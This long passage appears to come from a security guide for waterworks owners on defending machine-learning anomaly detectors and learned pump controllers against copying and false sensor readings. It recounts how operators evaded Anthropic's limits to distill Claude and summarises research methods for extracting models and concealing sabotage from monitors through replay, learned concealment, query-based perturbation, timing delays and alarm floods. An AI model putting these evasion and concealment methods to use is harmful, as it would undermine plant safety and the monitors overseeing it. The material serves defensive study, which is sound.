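Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, disputes the accusations in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He calls distillation a widely used technique and thinks the allegations are meant to hold back China's technology. The traffic figures are Anthropic's own, but a plant owner can learn from how the operators got around the company's limits, whoever is right about the ethics.

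The operators evaded controls mainly by spreading their traffic across many accounts. In ten days, Moonshot sent about 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day. Alibaba's traffic peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 860 per account if the operators spread it evenly. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) reports that when Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests. OpenAI has told Congress about similar evasion through "third-party routers", according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

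Moonshot's requests were also hard to recognise by their content because real customers had written them. Infobae reports that the company secretly forwarded its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's. Alibaba's operators, by contrast, used the same fixed prompt across all their accounts, which let Anthropic link them to a single campaign, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

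Only some of this applies to a plant. The vendor's maintenance service is the closest equivalent to Claude, since it has outside users with accounts. But a vendor to waterworks may have only a few hundred customers, all with contracts and known addresses, so an attacker can't register 5,000 fake ones and is more likely to use stolen passwords.

Anthropic's investigators could look for unusual query volume, but a plant could not rely on that signal, because 5,305 queries to a small detector would not stand out in an ordinary morning's traffic. The language-model campaigns also targeted only selected abilities, such as coding and reasoning, while an attacker could copy nearly all of a small detector's behaviour.

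Cutting off an attacker is still worthwhile after they have copied the model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a White House official's argument that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. A copy of the plant's detector could also become outdated, because the data engineer retrains the detector every month and an attacker who can no longer query it can't use its answers to update the copy.

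### Limits on volume

In *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) reviewed more than 100 papers on model extraction and its defences. They found that many defences either fail against an attacker who adapts or work only under specific conditions. Rate limits, which cap the number of queries per account, are an example of the second kind.

The example plant's detector receives 86,400 legitimate queries a day, one per second. A linear copy takes 52 queries, or 0.06% of that daily total. To keep an attacker below 52 queries a day, the owner would have to slow the detector to about one reading every 28 minutes, which is far too slow to protect a pump that is running dry. Even the 5,305 queries needed to copy a small neural network amount to less than 90 minutes of normal traffic.

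A cap set slightly above normal use protects a complicated model better than a simple one. If the owner allows 1% extra, or 864 queries a day, an attacker who uses only this allowance can copy the linear model within the first day and the small network with exact scores in just over six days. If the network returns only labels, the attacker needs 106,100 queries, which take about four months, and the data engineer will have retrained the detector several times by then. The allowance may be too small during an incident, when engineers want to rerun old data, so somebody on shift must be able to raise it.

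Rate limits suit the maintenance service much better. If the plant has 12 pumps and sends one row of data a day for each, the vendor can set the limit at 20 queries a day without inconveniencing anybody. An attacker with the plant's password then has eight spare queries a day, and a copy that takes 5,305 queries would need almost two years. With passwords from 30 such waterworks, the attacker would need only about three weeks. The vendor should therefore compare traffic across customers as well as count each customer's queries.

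### Control over the inputs

For the plant's detector, who chooses the inputs matters more than how many queries are allowed. Suppose two flow meters on the same pipe always give the same reading, and the detector weights them 3 and −1. An attacker who only records data will see the score rise by 2 for each extra unit of flow. A copy with weights of 1 and 1 would fit every recorded row perfectly, whether the attacker had 52 rows or 86,400.

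The error appears when the attacker tries to use the copy. If they falsify the first meter by 10 units and leave the second alone, the copy's score rises by 10 but the detector's rises by 30. The attacker may think the change is safe, make it, and set off an alarm. If they had been able to choose the inputs freely, they could have found both weights by changing one meter at a time.

In a real plant, the readings from two meters never match perfectly. If the model returns exact scores, even tiny differences between the readings will eventually reveal the separate weight on each meter. Rounding the scores hides many of these differences, so rounding helps most when users cannot choose the inputs.

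Photographs vary much more than the readings of a process that engineers try to keep steady, so the success of Oliynyk and colleagues' attackers with randomly selected photographs may not carry over to industrial control. The generated images in the same study may be a closer comparison. After 45,000 queries, one copy had 93% fidelity on generated images but only 77% on real photographs, so an attacker who tested it on generated images would have overrated it. An intruder who has recorded only a few quiet weeks could make the same mistake, though none of these studies tested this on plant data.

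The owner can apply this by making the detector accept readings only from the historian and by removing any form or test page where a user can type in values. Incomplete rows can also help an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the queries needed to copy one decision tree, a model made of branching yes-or-no rules, from about 101,000 to 29,600 by leaving out some inputs. But a detector that rejects every incomplete row would stop working when a sensor fails, so it is better for the plant's own software to fill the gap, for example with the last good reading.

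The restriction mainly burdens engineers, who can no longer test how the live detector would respond to an unusual reading. They need a separate test version for that, which is one more copy to protect. The restriction also does not stop an intruder who can alter sensor data, or open a valve and watch the score. Opening valves is slower than typing in numbers, though, and operators may notice a tank draining.

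### Coarser answers

Hiding the exact score makes each query less informative. If a detector returns only "alarm" or "no alarm", the linear detector takes 10 to 50 times as many queries to copy, and the small neural network about 20 times as many. At one chosen query a second, copying the linear detector takes up to 43 minutes instead of 52 seconds, and copying the network takes 29 hours instead of 90 minutes. The extra time helps if somebody is watching for intruders, but it will not stop a patient attacker.

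Rounding the score is less effective. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests on linear models with several classes, rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still worked much better than with labels alone. Rounding a confidence value also doesn't protect a decision tree that predicts a number, such as the days until a pump needs service, because the prediction itself can show which branch the model used. The vendor would have to round the prediction as well, perhaps to the nearest week.

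Hiding the exact score gives operators less warning. When they can see that a score has been climbing for an hour, they have time to inspect the tank before any alarm, but a "normal" label hides that rise. One compromise is to show most users a few broad bands and reserve the exact score for the people who investigate alarms. The studies don't specify how broad the bands should be.

Deliberately giving some wrong answers is a worse idea in a plant. Oliynyk and colleagues tested two defences that altered about 1% of the labels, and in most cases the copy's performance fell by no more than one percentage point. At that rate, the example detector would give 864 wrong answers a day, twice the 432 seconds of alarms in the earlier example.

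The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers of language models, but it also reports that the copiers have quality checks to detect such countermeasures. In a plant, giving altered answers to a legitimate user suspected by mistake could lead to a missed alarm, so an owner should block a suspicious account and never give it false results.

### Query monitoring

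Monitoring works best against attackers who choose their inputs. Someone searching for the detector's boundary may change one signal while holding the other 50 constant, or repeatedly halve the same interval. Real plants do not produce either pattern. When a pump starts, for example, the flow, tank levels and power use all change together, so a few simple checks could catch a careless search.

Monitors would not catch someone who uses ordinary readings. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a monitor treating realistic inputs as suspicious will also flag honest users. A monitor that wrongly flags just 0.1% of the detector's readings would produce 86 false reports a day, and staff would probably stop reading them within a week. Logs of access to the historian and the scores are more useful against an attacker who only records data.

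The methods used against the language-model campaigns are more helpful for the vendor's service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that Anthropic looks for coordinated activity across accounts and has tightened its identity checks for high-risk account types. The joint advisory suggests watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance. A maintenance vendor also knows roughly how many pumps each customer owns, so if a town with 12 pumps suddenly sends data for 300, the vendor can call the town.

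### Watermarks

A watermark helps a model's owner prove that someone has copied it. In one common method, the owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs. A copy may give the same answers, so the owner can check a suspected copy by sending it those inputs. In a plant, the secret inputs must be readings that could never occur in the real process, or the watermark becomes a hidden fault in the detector.

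Even a perfect watermark does not prevent extraction. Oliynyk and colleagues describe this kind of defence as providing evidence after the event. It could help the maintenance vendor in court against a competitor who sells a copied service, but it is almost useless against a saboteur, who will keep the copy on a private computer where the plant owner cannot test it.

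## Protect a learned controller from being copied by observation

An attacker can copy the example plant's pump controller without querying it. The readings it receives and the pump settings it sends usually cross the plant network unencrypted, so anyone who can read the traffic can collect 86,400 input-output pairs a day. Rate limits and query monitoring don't help, because the attacker only reads traffic.

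Attackers can sometimes listen to a plant's traffic without first gaining access to the plant. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* that wireless networks reach beyond a site's boundary and that attackers can easily intercept badly secured ones. A radio link to a remote tank may not appear on the network diagram, so the owner should check for such links when taking the inventory.

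*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes how engineers record the decisions of a slow controller, such as one that solves an optimisation problem at every step, and train a neural network to make the same decisions faster. The survey found only a few uses of this approach in hardware, including power electronics and robotics. An attacker with recordings of a controller's decisions could use the same training methods to copy it.

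### What recordings leave out

Conventional linear controllers are the easiest to copy. *Covert Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2016) describes an attacker who records a controller's inputs and outputs, then searches for the coefficients that reproduce the outputs from the inputs. The paper compares this to breaking a cipher with known pairs of plain and encrypted messages, with the coefficients as the secret key.

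Recording is hard to notice, but recordings of a steady process reveal little about the controller. Suppose the pump controller holds a tank at 3 metres and usually runs the pump at 60% of full speed. The recordings would fit both a controller that speeds up to 80% when the level drops to 2 metres and one that goes straight to 100%. For this reason, *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks* (2026) considers purely passive recording insufficient under steady operation. An attacker can disturb the process to learn more, but careless disturbances are easy to detect.

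*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) also proves limits for every algorithm that learns continuous actions, such as valve positions, from recordings alone. A waterworks probably reveals more about its controller than a chemical plant with constant output, because demand for water rises every morning and falls at night. Even so, a few months of recordings might never include a nearly empty tank, the condition a saboteur would most like to know about.

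### Listing the candidates before watching the controller

Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, fill these gaps with information about the controller's training. Their attacker wants a copy π̂ whose output stays within a chosen error ψ of the real controller π in every state *s*, including states that nobody has observed:

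max over all *s* of ‖π̂(*s*) − π(*s*)‖ ≤ ψ

This is stricter than fidelity, which only counts agreements on a set of test inputs. An attacker cannot guarantee it from observations alone, and also needs the network's architecture and approximate knowledge of both how the process responds to commands and the reward, the formula that scored the controller during training. A pump controller's reward might subtract points for using electricity and for letting the tank level leave a set band.

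The offline phase takes place before the attacker has observed anything. Training adjusts the network's parameters as long as this raises the total reward, so a finished controller should be at a peak, where small changes no longer help. The attacker tries to list every possible peak:

1. Choose a grid of parameter settings and simulate a controller with each one to estimate its total reward.
2. Raise one parameter by a small step *c*, simulate again, and divide the change in reward by *c* to get the slope. Repeat this for every parameter.
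3. Fit a smooth function to these slopes to estimate them between the grid points.
4. Use a constraint solver to list the settings where all the slopes could be zero, allowing for error. Each new candidate must be at least a distance *b* from the earlier ones.

The allowance for error is *cL* + 2*m*/*c* plus the errors from fitting and sampling, where *c* is the step size, *L* limits how fast the slope changes, and *m* is the largest error in the attacker's estimate of the reward. Sajid and colleagues used a step of 0.05, which multiplies *m* by 40, so an attacker with a poor simulator needs a large allowance, which lets in more candidates.

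If a unit change in the parameters changes the controller's output by at most *G*, a spacing *b* of ψ/*G* or less guarantees that at least one candidate stays within ψ of the real controller everywhere.

In the online phase, the attacker watches the real controller. For each observed state, they calculate what every remaining candidate would have done and discard those that are off by more than ψ. A candidate that meets the goal always survives. Sajid and colleagues tested this on two standard simulated tasks, running the online phase 25 times for each:

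| | Pendulum | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed error ψ | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Candidates before any observation | 2,047 | 9,136 |
| Candidates within *b* of the real parameters | 5 | 7 |
| Average number left after 150 observations | 4.24 | 6.13 |
| Fewest and most left | 1 and 13 | 2 and 23 |
| Largest error of the best copy in one run | 0.037 | 0.463 |

The pump controller produces 150 observations in two and a half minutes, but a candidate that matches that many observations is not always a good copy. In one mountain car run, three candidates matched all 150 observations to within 0.55, and one of them exceeded that error in other states. The limit was also loose, because the controller's output runs from −1 to 1 in the usual version of this task, which makes 0.55 more than a quarter of the full range.

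### Why the method does not scale

The pendulum's controller had only 11 parameters. Sajid and colleagues don't report how fine their grid was, but even a coarse one with three values per parameter has 3¹¹ = 177,147 points. Finding the slopes takes 12 simulations per point, or about 2.1 million simulations, which is manageable for such a simple task. With 100 parameters, the same grid has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ points, and a computer that checked a billion points a second would need more than 10³¹ years. Even a small pump controller with ten inputs, 20 hidden units and one output has 241 parameters.

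The guarantee also depends on training reaching a peak, but engineers may stop training once a controller works well enough. Sajid and colleagues estimated *G* and several similar limits from data, so the guarantee is only as reliable as those estimates. They also assume a controller with no memory, one that always responds the same way to the same readings.

An owner shouldn't rely on memory for protection, though. *On the confidentiality of controller states under sensor attacks* (2020) shows that an attacker who knows the full model and sees all the measurements can track the controller's internal state perfectly if the controller is stable by itself. An unstable controller would prevent this but would also limit how well the system can perform, so the paper recommends one only for processes that need one.

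### Copies without a guarantee

An attacker who can accept an imperfect copy doesn't need the grid. Research on this is still fairly thin. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls extraction attacks on such controllers "limited" and describes two methods based on imitation.

In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used recordings to attack a controller without querying it. The attacker had 20 recorded runs of the controller, 6,000 steps in all, and a simulator of the same task with its reward. The attacker trained a stand-in controller in the simulator and compared the states it reached with those in the recordings to estimate which states the real controller avoids. The attacker then used the stand-in to choose small changes to the real controller's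 inputs that would push it into those states.

The researchers tried this on a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. The altered inputs sent it off the track in 17 of 19 runs. The robot stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and in all five runs with random input changes of the same size.

Keeping the real controller's parameters secret only partly protected it. When the attacker used the stand-in, the robot spent 65% of each run off the track or over its speed or turning limits, compared with 82% when the attacker could use the real parameters. With so few runs, that difference could be chance. Secrecy helped more against a simpler attack, reducing the figure from 84% to 35%.

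In simulation, Fan and colleagues also attacked controllers using recordings of a different controller doing the same task, and the median damage was about the same as with recordings of the target. If another waterworks with a nearly identical process published its logs, an attacker might be able to use them against the example plant. The researchers did not test whether the attack works when the physical process differs, as it usually does between plants.

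The 6,000 steps correspond to 100 minutes of the pump controller's traffic. An attacker would probably need to record for much longer, because a steady plant passes through fewer different states than a robot driving around a track.

Adding noise to shared recordings is an unreliable defence. Fan and colleagues found that contaminating the data weakened the attack in one drone task but made it up to 25 times as damaging in another. An owner who shares recordings with researchers or vendors should therefore limit who has access to them and for how long.

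### Protecting the simulator and the reward

Both attacks need a simulator and a reward, so an owner should protect these as carefully as the controller's parameters. The example plant's installer probably has both on its test system. Copies may also be in project reports, conference slides or a former contractor's files. The reward's general aim cannot be hidden, since anyone could guess that a waterworks wants to save electricity without emptying its tanks. A simulator fitted to the plant's own data is much harder to guess.

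Retraining gives less protection here than it does for the anomaly detector. If the engineers retrain the pump controller with the same reward and simulator, it should end up at one of the peaks already on Sajid and colleagues' list, so the attacker would only have to repeat the online phase.

### Signing or encrypting the readings

The owner also has to protect the traffic. Signing lets a receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it, but the content stays readable unless it is also encrypted. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* describes a CISA study in which many of the plant operators interviewed assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything.

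CISA seems to give conflicting advice about protecting process values. In its April 2026 zero-trust guide, CISA puts signing first and says frequent process values are often not worth encrypting on devices with little computing power. In the December 2025 AI guide, CISA and its partners warn that pressures, temperatures and flow rates can reveal how a system behaves, and that securing them can be important for protecting intellectual property.

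The advice to sign first fits local links between devices, especially old ones. A single tank-level reading is of little use a minute later, but a false one can make a pump run dry. Signing does not prevent copying, but it makes the copy harder to use for sabotage, because the controller can reject readings altered on the network. Signing cannot reveal a false reading from a sensor that the attacker has tampered with directly.

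The warning about process values matters more where someone could record them for a long time. A month of tank levels and pump settings contains about 2.6 million training examples. NCSC similarly considers authentication and integrity essential in field networks, and says encryption becomes critical where traffic crosses a network boundary. CISA's zero-trust guide also calls for encrypting all data flows into and out of the control network.

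For the example plant, this leads to the following choices:

| Data | Sign | Encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| Readings and pump settings on the local wired network | Yes, through a gateway if the PLC can't | If the equipment can handle it |
| The same data over radio or between sites | Yes | Yes |
| Historian extracts and controller logs sent outside the control network | Yes | Yes |
| The installer's remote connection | Yes | Yes |
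| Time-critical safety messages | If they still arrive in time | Usually not |

The local link needs more thought for a learned controller than for an ordinary sensor because it carries both the controller's inputs and its outputs. Encrypting the link is worthwhile if the PLCs can handle the extra computation, but signing should come first if the owner can do only one.

Timing is unlikely to be a problem for a controller that acts once a second. Some protection messages in power systems must arrive within 3 milliseconds, according to Help Net Security, and operators worry that even signing them could make them late. Cost is a more likely obstacle for a small waterworks. Operators told CISA that upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did.

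Another risk is that certificates, the digital credentials devices use to prove their identity, can expire. A system that rejects messages with an expired certificate could drop a critical one. Some operators therefore considered not enforcing expiry dates at first and tightening the rules later. CISA regards signing as generally safer than full encryption here, because operations can continue after a certificate expires if the messages remain readable.

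CISA suggests that owners who need encryption concentrate on details such as device addresses and function codes, which show what a message is for. Encrypting only these details would make it harder to tell which number is a tank level and which is a pump setting. An attacker might still work that out from how the numbers change together, so this protects less well against copying than encrypting the values too.

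*Application of the unified control and detection framework* (2021) proposes sending specially encoded signals instead of the measurements and commands. According to the paper, an eavesdropper without prior knowledge would find it almost impossible to identify the plant's dynamics directly from these signals. But an attacker like the one in Sajid and colleagues' study starts with such knowledge, and the scheme requires a redesigned controller, so ordinary encryption is more practical for most owners.

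Encryption protects data only in transit. An intruder on the controller's server or the historian can read the values after the system has decrypted them, so those machines need their own access controls.

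## Test whether false sensor readings can mislead the model

Signed messages and access controls cannot keep out every false reading, for instance when an attacker has taken over a PLC. The owner therefore needs to know how the anomaly detector and the pump controller respond to false readings designed to look normal.

Published tests give very different results. In some, tiny changes to sensor readings make a detector miss attacks completely. In another, the attacker could avoid detection only by giving up the attack. Most of the difference seems to come from where in the system the attacker is, how many sensors they control, and whether they can try out readings on the detector first. Owners can check all three for their own plant.

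### How the detector decides

Suppose the example plant's detector works by reconstruction, a common design in the research literature. Engineers train a neural network, usually an autoencoder, to reproduce readings from normal operation. An autoencoder passes the readings through a middle layer too small to hold each one separately, so it has to learn how the signals move together in order to rebuild them. It reproduces readings that break these patterns less accurately.

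Engineers first scale the signals so that a metre of water and a bar of pressure count in comparable units. For readings *x*₁ to *x*₅₁ and reconstructions *r*₁ to *r*₅₁, the detector then averages the squared errors:

score = ((*x*₁ − *r*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *r*₂)² + … + (*x*₅₁ − *r*₅₁)²) / 51

The detector raises an alarm if its score, the mean squared reconstruction error across all 51 signals, is above a threshold, say 0.05. If one tank level is off by 1.5 scaled units and the network reproduces everything else perfectly, the score is 2.25/51 = 0.044 and there is no alarm. If the detector averaged the error over only the 10 signals in that tank's treatment stage, the score would be 2.25/10 = 0.225, more than four times the threshold.

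Averaging over many signals therefore lets an attacker falsify a single reading by a larger amount. With 51 signals, one reading can be off by up to √(51 × 0.05) = 1.6 units, compared with 0.7 units in a group of 10. The actual limit is lower because the other signals always have some error too.

However, splitting the signals into groups causes more false alarms. Engineers often set the threshold at the score that 0.5% of the training data exceeds, which amounts to 432 seconds of false alarms a day at one reading per second. With five groups, each with its own threshold, the total could be up to 36 minutes a day. The owner would probably have to raise the thresholds, which would let through some false readings that the split would otherwise have caught.

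Many detectors also average the score over a short period to avoid alarms from brief glitches. Suppose an attacker makes one signal wrong by 3 units for 10 seconds. The score during those seconds is 9/51 = 0.18, well above the threshold, but the average over a minute is only 0.03.

In *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) instead divided each signal's error by the largest error that signal had shown in training, then compared the biggest result with the threshold. This prevents 50 good signals from masking one bad one. But a single noisy sensor can cause false alarms, so they required the error to stay high for a set time.

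### What the plant rules out

Attackers have less freedom to falsify sensor readings than to alter images, where they can change any pixel to any colour. A level sensor in a 4-metre tank cannot report 6 metres, and a valve that is either open or closed has only two values. A thermometer that jumps from 10 to 50 degrees in a second looks broken and may trip a safety system. Signals also depend on each other, so if more water flows into a tank than out, the level should rise. A plant usually has several PLCs, and an intruder who takes over one controls only the sensors connected to it.

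Attackers can learn many of these rules from recordings. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) describes a method that looks for weighted sums of signals that stay almost constant in normal operation, then makes only changes that preserve those sums. With the same limit on the size of the changes, its success score was 91.2 on data from SWaT, the small water treatment plant in Singapore, but only 25.6 on data from WADI, a water distribution testbed at the same university. A result from one plant therefore does not reliably predict the result at another.

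An attacker can sometimes mislead a model by controlling only a few sensors. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) reports that Zizzo and colleagues hid real attacks on SWaT from a neural-network detector by changing an average of 2.87 of its 12 sensors.

### Hiding an attack that is already under way

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) places the attacker between the PLCs and the SCADA system that feeds the detector. The attacker has already disturbed the process by other means, such as switching a pump, and only has to hide the result. The PLCs still receive true readings.

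They compared three ways of doing this:

- Replay: the attacker sends readings recorded at the same time on an earlier, normal day.
- Search: the attacker knows the detector and its threshold. They find the signal with the largest error, try other values from its normal range, and repeat until the score is low enough.
- Learned concealment: the attacker knows only that the detector works by reconstruction. They record normal traffic and train their own autoencoder on it, which turns abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. It never queries the detector.

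The table shows recall, the share of attack rows that the detector flags. "One PLC" means the attacker could read all the signals but change only those from a single PLC.

| Concealment | BATADAL, all signals | BATADAL, one PLC | WADI, all signals | WADI, one PLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Replay | 0 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Search | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
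| Learned | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

Replay works best when the attacker controls every signal, because the detector then receives only readings from an ordinary day. It works much less well with partial control. When Erba and colleagues replayed selected groups of signals in the simulated BATADAL network, the old readings clashed with the live ones, and the detector usually flagged more rows than it did with no concealment unless the attacker controlled at least 40 of the 43 signals.

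Learned concealment is the most worrying of the three for a plant owner because it requires little access or data. An attacker who could read and change only one PLC's signals still reduced recall to 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI. An attacker who controlled all the signals needed only 16 hours of WADI recordings to reduce recall to 0.24. Recall was higher, at 0.31, when the attacker had the full recordings, so the exact figures probably depend considerably on the particular training run.

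The learned method takes about 5 milliseconds per row on a laptop. The search took 0.6 seconds on average on WADI, where readings are one second apart, which leaves little time before the next reading. The same concealed data also worked against two other kinds of neural-network detector.

Erba and colleagues then ran the detector live on the WADI testbed. They disturbed the real equipment in five ways, for between 1 and 22 minutes each. The detector caught four of the five disturbances without concealment, but none when they were concealed with either the search or the learned method. The researchers changed the readings in software instead of intercepting network traffic, and they assumed the attacker could control every signal. The detector had learned from only 15 hours of normal operation.

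The recall figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success because they count rows instead of whole attacks. If an attack on the example plant lasts 20 minutes and recall is 0.12, the detector still flags about 144 seconds of it. An operator might well notice, depending on how the alarm combines the flagged seconds. But the detectors were already missing a third or more of the attack rows before anyone tried to hide them.

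### Trying out readings on the detector

In *FEVA-ICS* (June 2026), Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues tested a wider range of models. They attacked 14 detectors, ten trained on SWaT data and four on BATADAL, without using any knowledge of the detectors' inner workings.

The main attack, CorrShift, works on SWaT data one minute at a time. It picks a sensor and shifts all its readings in that minute by about 1% of their range. It also shifts each of the other sensors up or down, depending on whether that sensor normally moves with or against the chosen one. The attack then checks the detector's output, repeats this for each sensor and keeps the version that causes the most mistakes. It does not change the data for on/off equipment such as pumps, so that the original sabotage stays in the data.

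| Detector | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.985 | 0 | 0.978 | 0 |
| Convolutional network | 0.997 | 0 | 0.991 | 0 |
| Autoencoder with memory of past readings | 0.816 | 0 | 0.801 | 0.0001 |
| Naive Bayes (a simple probability model) | 0.844 | 0.502 | 0.850 | 0 |
| Support vector machine (SVM) | 0.960 | 0.121 | 0.851 | 1 |
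| Neural network with a smoothing filter | 0.978 | 0.674 | 0.854 | 0.985 |

The convolutional network had almost perfect results on unaltered data but got every row wrong when the data was altered. This supports the warning in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) that good detection on unaltered data is not evidence of robustness.

An accuracy of 0 means that the detector labeled every attack row normal and every normal row an attack. A saboteur who wants to stay hidden would not want the false alarms, since constant alarms attract attention. Recall, the share of attack rows detected, is the better measure of concealment, and it fell to zero or almost zero for 10 of the 14 detectors.

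Ghosh and colleagues write that the SVM and the network with the smoothing filter kept some robustness. This seems to be wrong for the SVM. After the attack, its recall was 1, but its accuracy and precision (the share of alarms that are correct) were both 0.121. A detector that flags every row would get exactly these figures, because about 12.1% of the SWaT rows are attack rows. The SVM was therefore probably flagging every row.

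The filtered network did better, still flagging 98% of attack rows after the CorrShift attack. But its precision fell from 0.957 to 0.269, which corresponds to false alarms on about 37% of normal rows. The filter averages out short-lived changes, which Ghosh and colleagues suggest weakened the attack.

### How realistic the free queries are

CorrShift needs the detector's output for each trial. SWaT has 25 sensors, so the attack makes about 25 trials for each minute of data. A live detector that reads one row a second would take 25 minutes to process them, and by then the state of the industrial process would have changed. Many of the trials would also trigger alarms. Erba and colleagues ruled out queries to the live detector for this reason.

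CorrShift also shifts the readings from every sensor it is allowed to change, which in most plants would require control of several PLCs, so its results are close to a worst case. They become realistic if the attacker has stolen the detector's files or can access an engineer's test version, because the trials can then run on the attacker's own computer at any speed.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested attackers who first trained a surrogate model and then used it to prepare the false readings. This worked less well. The surrogate agreed with the random forest on 98.3% of rows, yet the forest still flagged about 71% of attack rows after six versions of the attack, compared with none after CorrShift. Allowing much larger changes to the attack rows didn't help, as recall stayed between 0.71 and 0.79. The surrogate's high fidelity on ordinary data did not let this attacker reliably predict which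 readings would trigger an alarm.

An attacker might instead prepare readings on one detector and use them on another. Ghosh and colleagues tested four such pairs with CorrShift and with a surrogate-based attack, and between 12% and 96% of the altered rows also fooled the second detector. The lowest figure was the same for both attacks, and at 0.1214 it again equals the share of attack rows in SWaT. A detector that called every row normal would produce this figure, because it would misclassify exactly the attack rows. Ghosh and colleagues interpret the result as a failure caused by the two detectors handling time differently, but without the recall figure, we can't rule out that the altered readings hid every attack.

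### Deliberate floods of false alarms

Ghosh and colleagues treat causing false alarms as a separate attack goal. The attacker alters normal readings slightly so that the detector raises repeated alarms. Once staff have begun to ignore the alarms or have switched the detector off, the attacker starts the real attack, which may no longer need to be hidden.

The filtered network shows how serious this could be even for a detector that misses little. Its false alarms on 37% of normal rows would fill almost nine hours of a normal day at the example plant. Operators could not check them all, and correct alarms would look the same as false ones.

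Floods of false alarms are easier to produce than concealment in one respect, because the attacker doesn't have to keep a physical attack working while hiding it, but they are also much easier to notice. The owner should decide in advance who may silence the detector, for how long, and what replaces it in the meantime. A sudden flood with no visible cause in the process is a good reason to check the sensors and the network rather than raise the alarm threshold.

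An attacker may want the plant's engineers to raise the threshold. Doubling it from 0.05 to 0.10 would increase the largest error that could pass on a single signal from 1.6 to 2.3 units.

### When the false reading has to do the damage

Kravchik and Shabtai provide the strongest evidence in the defender's favour. Their attacker tampers with sensors before the readings reach the PLC, so the PLC and the detector receive the same false data. The false readings must make the PLC do something harmful while staying close enough to normal to avoid an alarm.

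The test used 18 attacks from the SWaT data that involved falsified sensor readings, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. A program adjusted the false readings step by step to reduce the detector's error. In one attack, a tank appears fuller than it is, so the plant lets it run too low. When the detector monitored only that tank's level, the program found readings that still showed the false high level but raised no alarm.

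When the researchers added one more signal to the detector, the program could avoid an alarm only by moving the readings back towards their true values, and the tank would no longer have run low. Some other attacks failed even against a single-signal detector. When the researchers limited the changes to 0.05 scaled units, every attempt failed.

Kravchik and Shabtai acknowledge that they used recorded data, so they could not check how a real plant would respond to the altered readings. They also acknowledge that attacks outside the dataset might be easier to hide.

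FEVA-ICS probably tested a different kind of detector from Kravchik and Shabtai's, although it cites their work as the model for its convolutional network, so its results may not refute theirs. The FEVA-ICS network reads one row at a time and caught 99% of attack rows before the readings were altered, whereas Kravchik and Shabtai's predicted future readings from past ones and caught 79%. Ghosh and colleagues also didn't simulate the physical effect of their altered readings. That effect might well survive, because shifts of 1% would leave most falsified tank levels nearly as false as before.

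Erba and colleagues reach a different conclusion because their attacker changes the data after the PLC has used it, so hiding the attack does not limit its physical effect. The owner should therefore trace where the detector gets its readings. If it takes them from the SCADA system or the historian, an intruder there can feed it normal readings while the tank empties. If it takes them from the same point as the PLC, the attacker faces the conflict that Kravchik and Shabtai describe. Moving the detector's data source may improve security more than replacing the model, although no study has compared the two directly.

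### Attacks on timing

In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) evaded detection by delaying genuine messages rather than changing readings. Their physical testbed used an industrial PLC to fill and empty a mixing tank. They used reinforcement learning to train one program to decide when and for how long to delay messages, and another to choose which messages to delay. The aim was to wear out valves and spoil the mixture without attracting attention. They trained the programs in simulation, then used them to attack the testbed.

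Against random delays, five neural-network detectors had a recall between 0.84 and 0.99. Against the trained attacker, recall depended heavily on what the attacker knew:

| Attacker's knowledge of the detectors | Recall against the cautious strategy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 to 0.70 |
| Partial | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Complete | 0.001 or less |

The cautious strategy pushed the process about 3% off its targets, while a more aggressive one pushed it 9% off but was generally easier to detect. An error of 3% may be harmless in a storage tank but serious in chemical dosing. Even when the attacker had no inside knowledge, about half of the detector's alarms were false.

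*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* also describes an attack that changes when network observations arrive without changing their values. Signing does not stop this attack, because a late message still carries a valid signature. The receiver also has to check when the sender produced the message. Pasikhani and colleagues expect delays to work best in slow processes such as blending, dosing and filtration, which are typical of a waterworks. In fast motion control, even a delay of a few milliseconds may be noticeable.

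### False readings and the pump controller

A learned controller acts on the inputs it receives and has no alarm threshold for an attacker to stay under. Small, well-chosen changes to those inputs can therefore mislead it, as they did the wheeled robot in Fan and colleagues' experiments.

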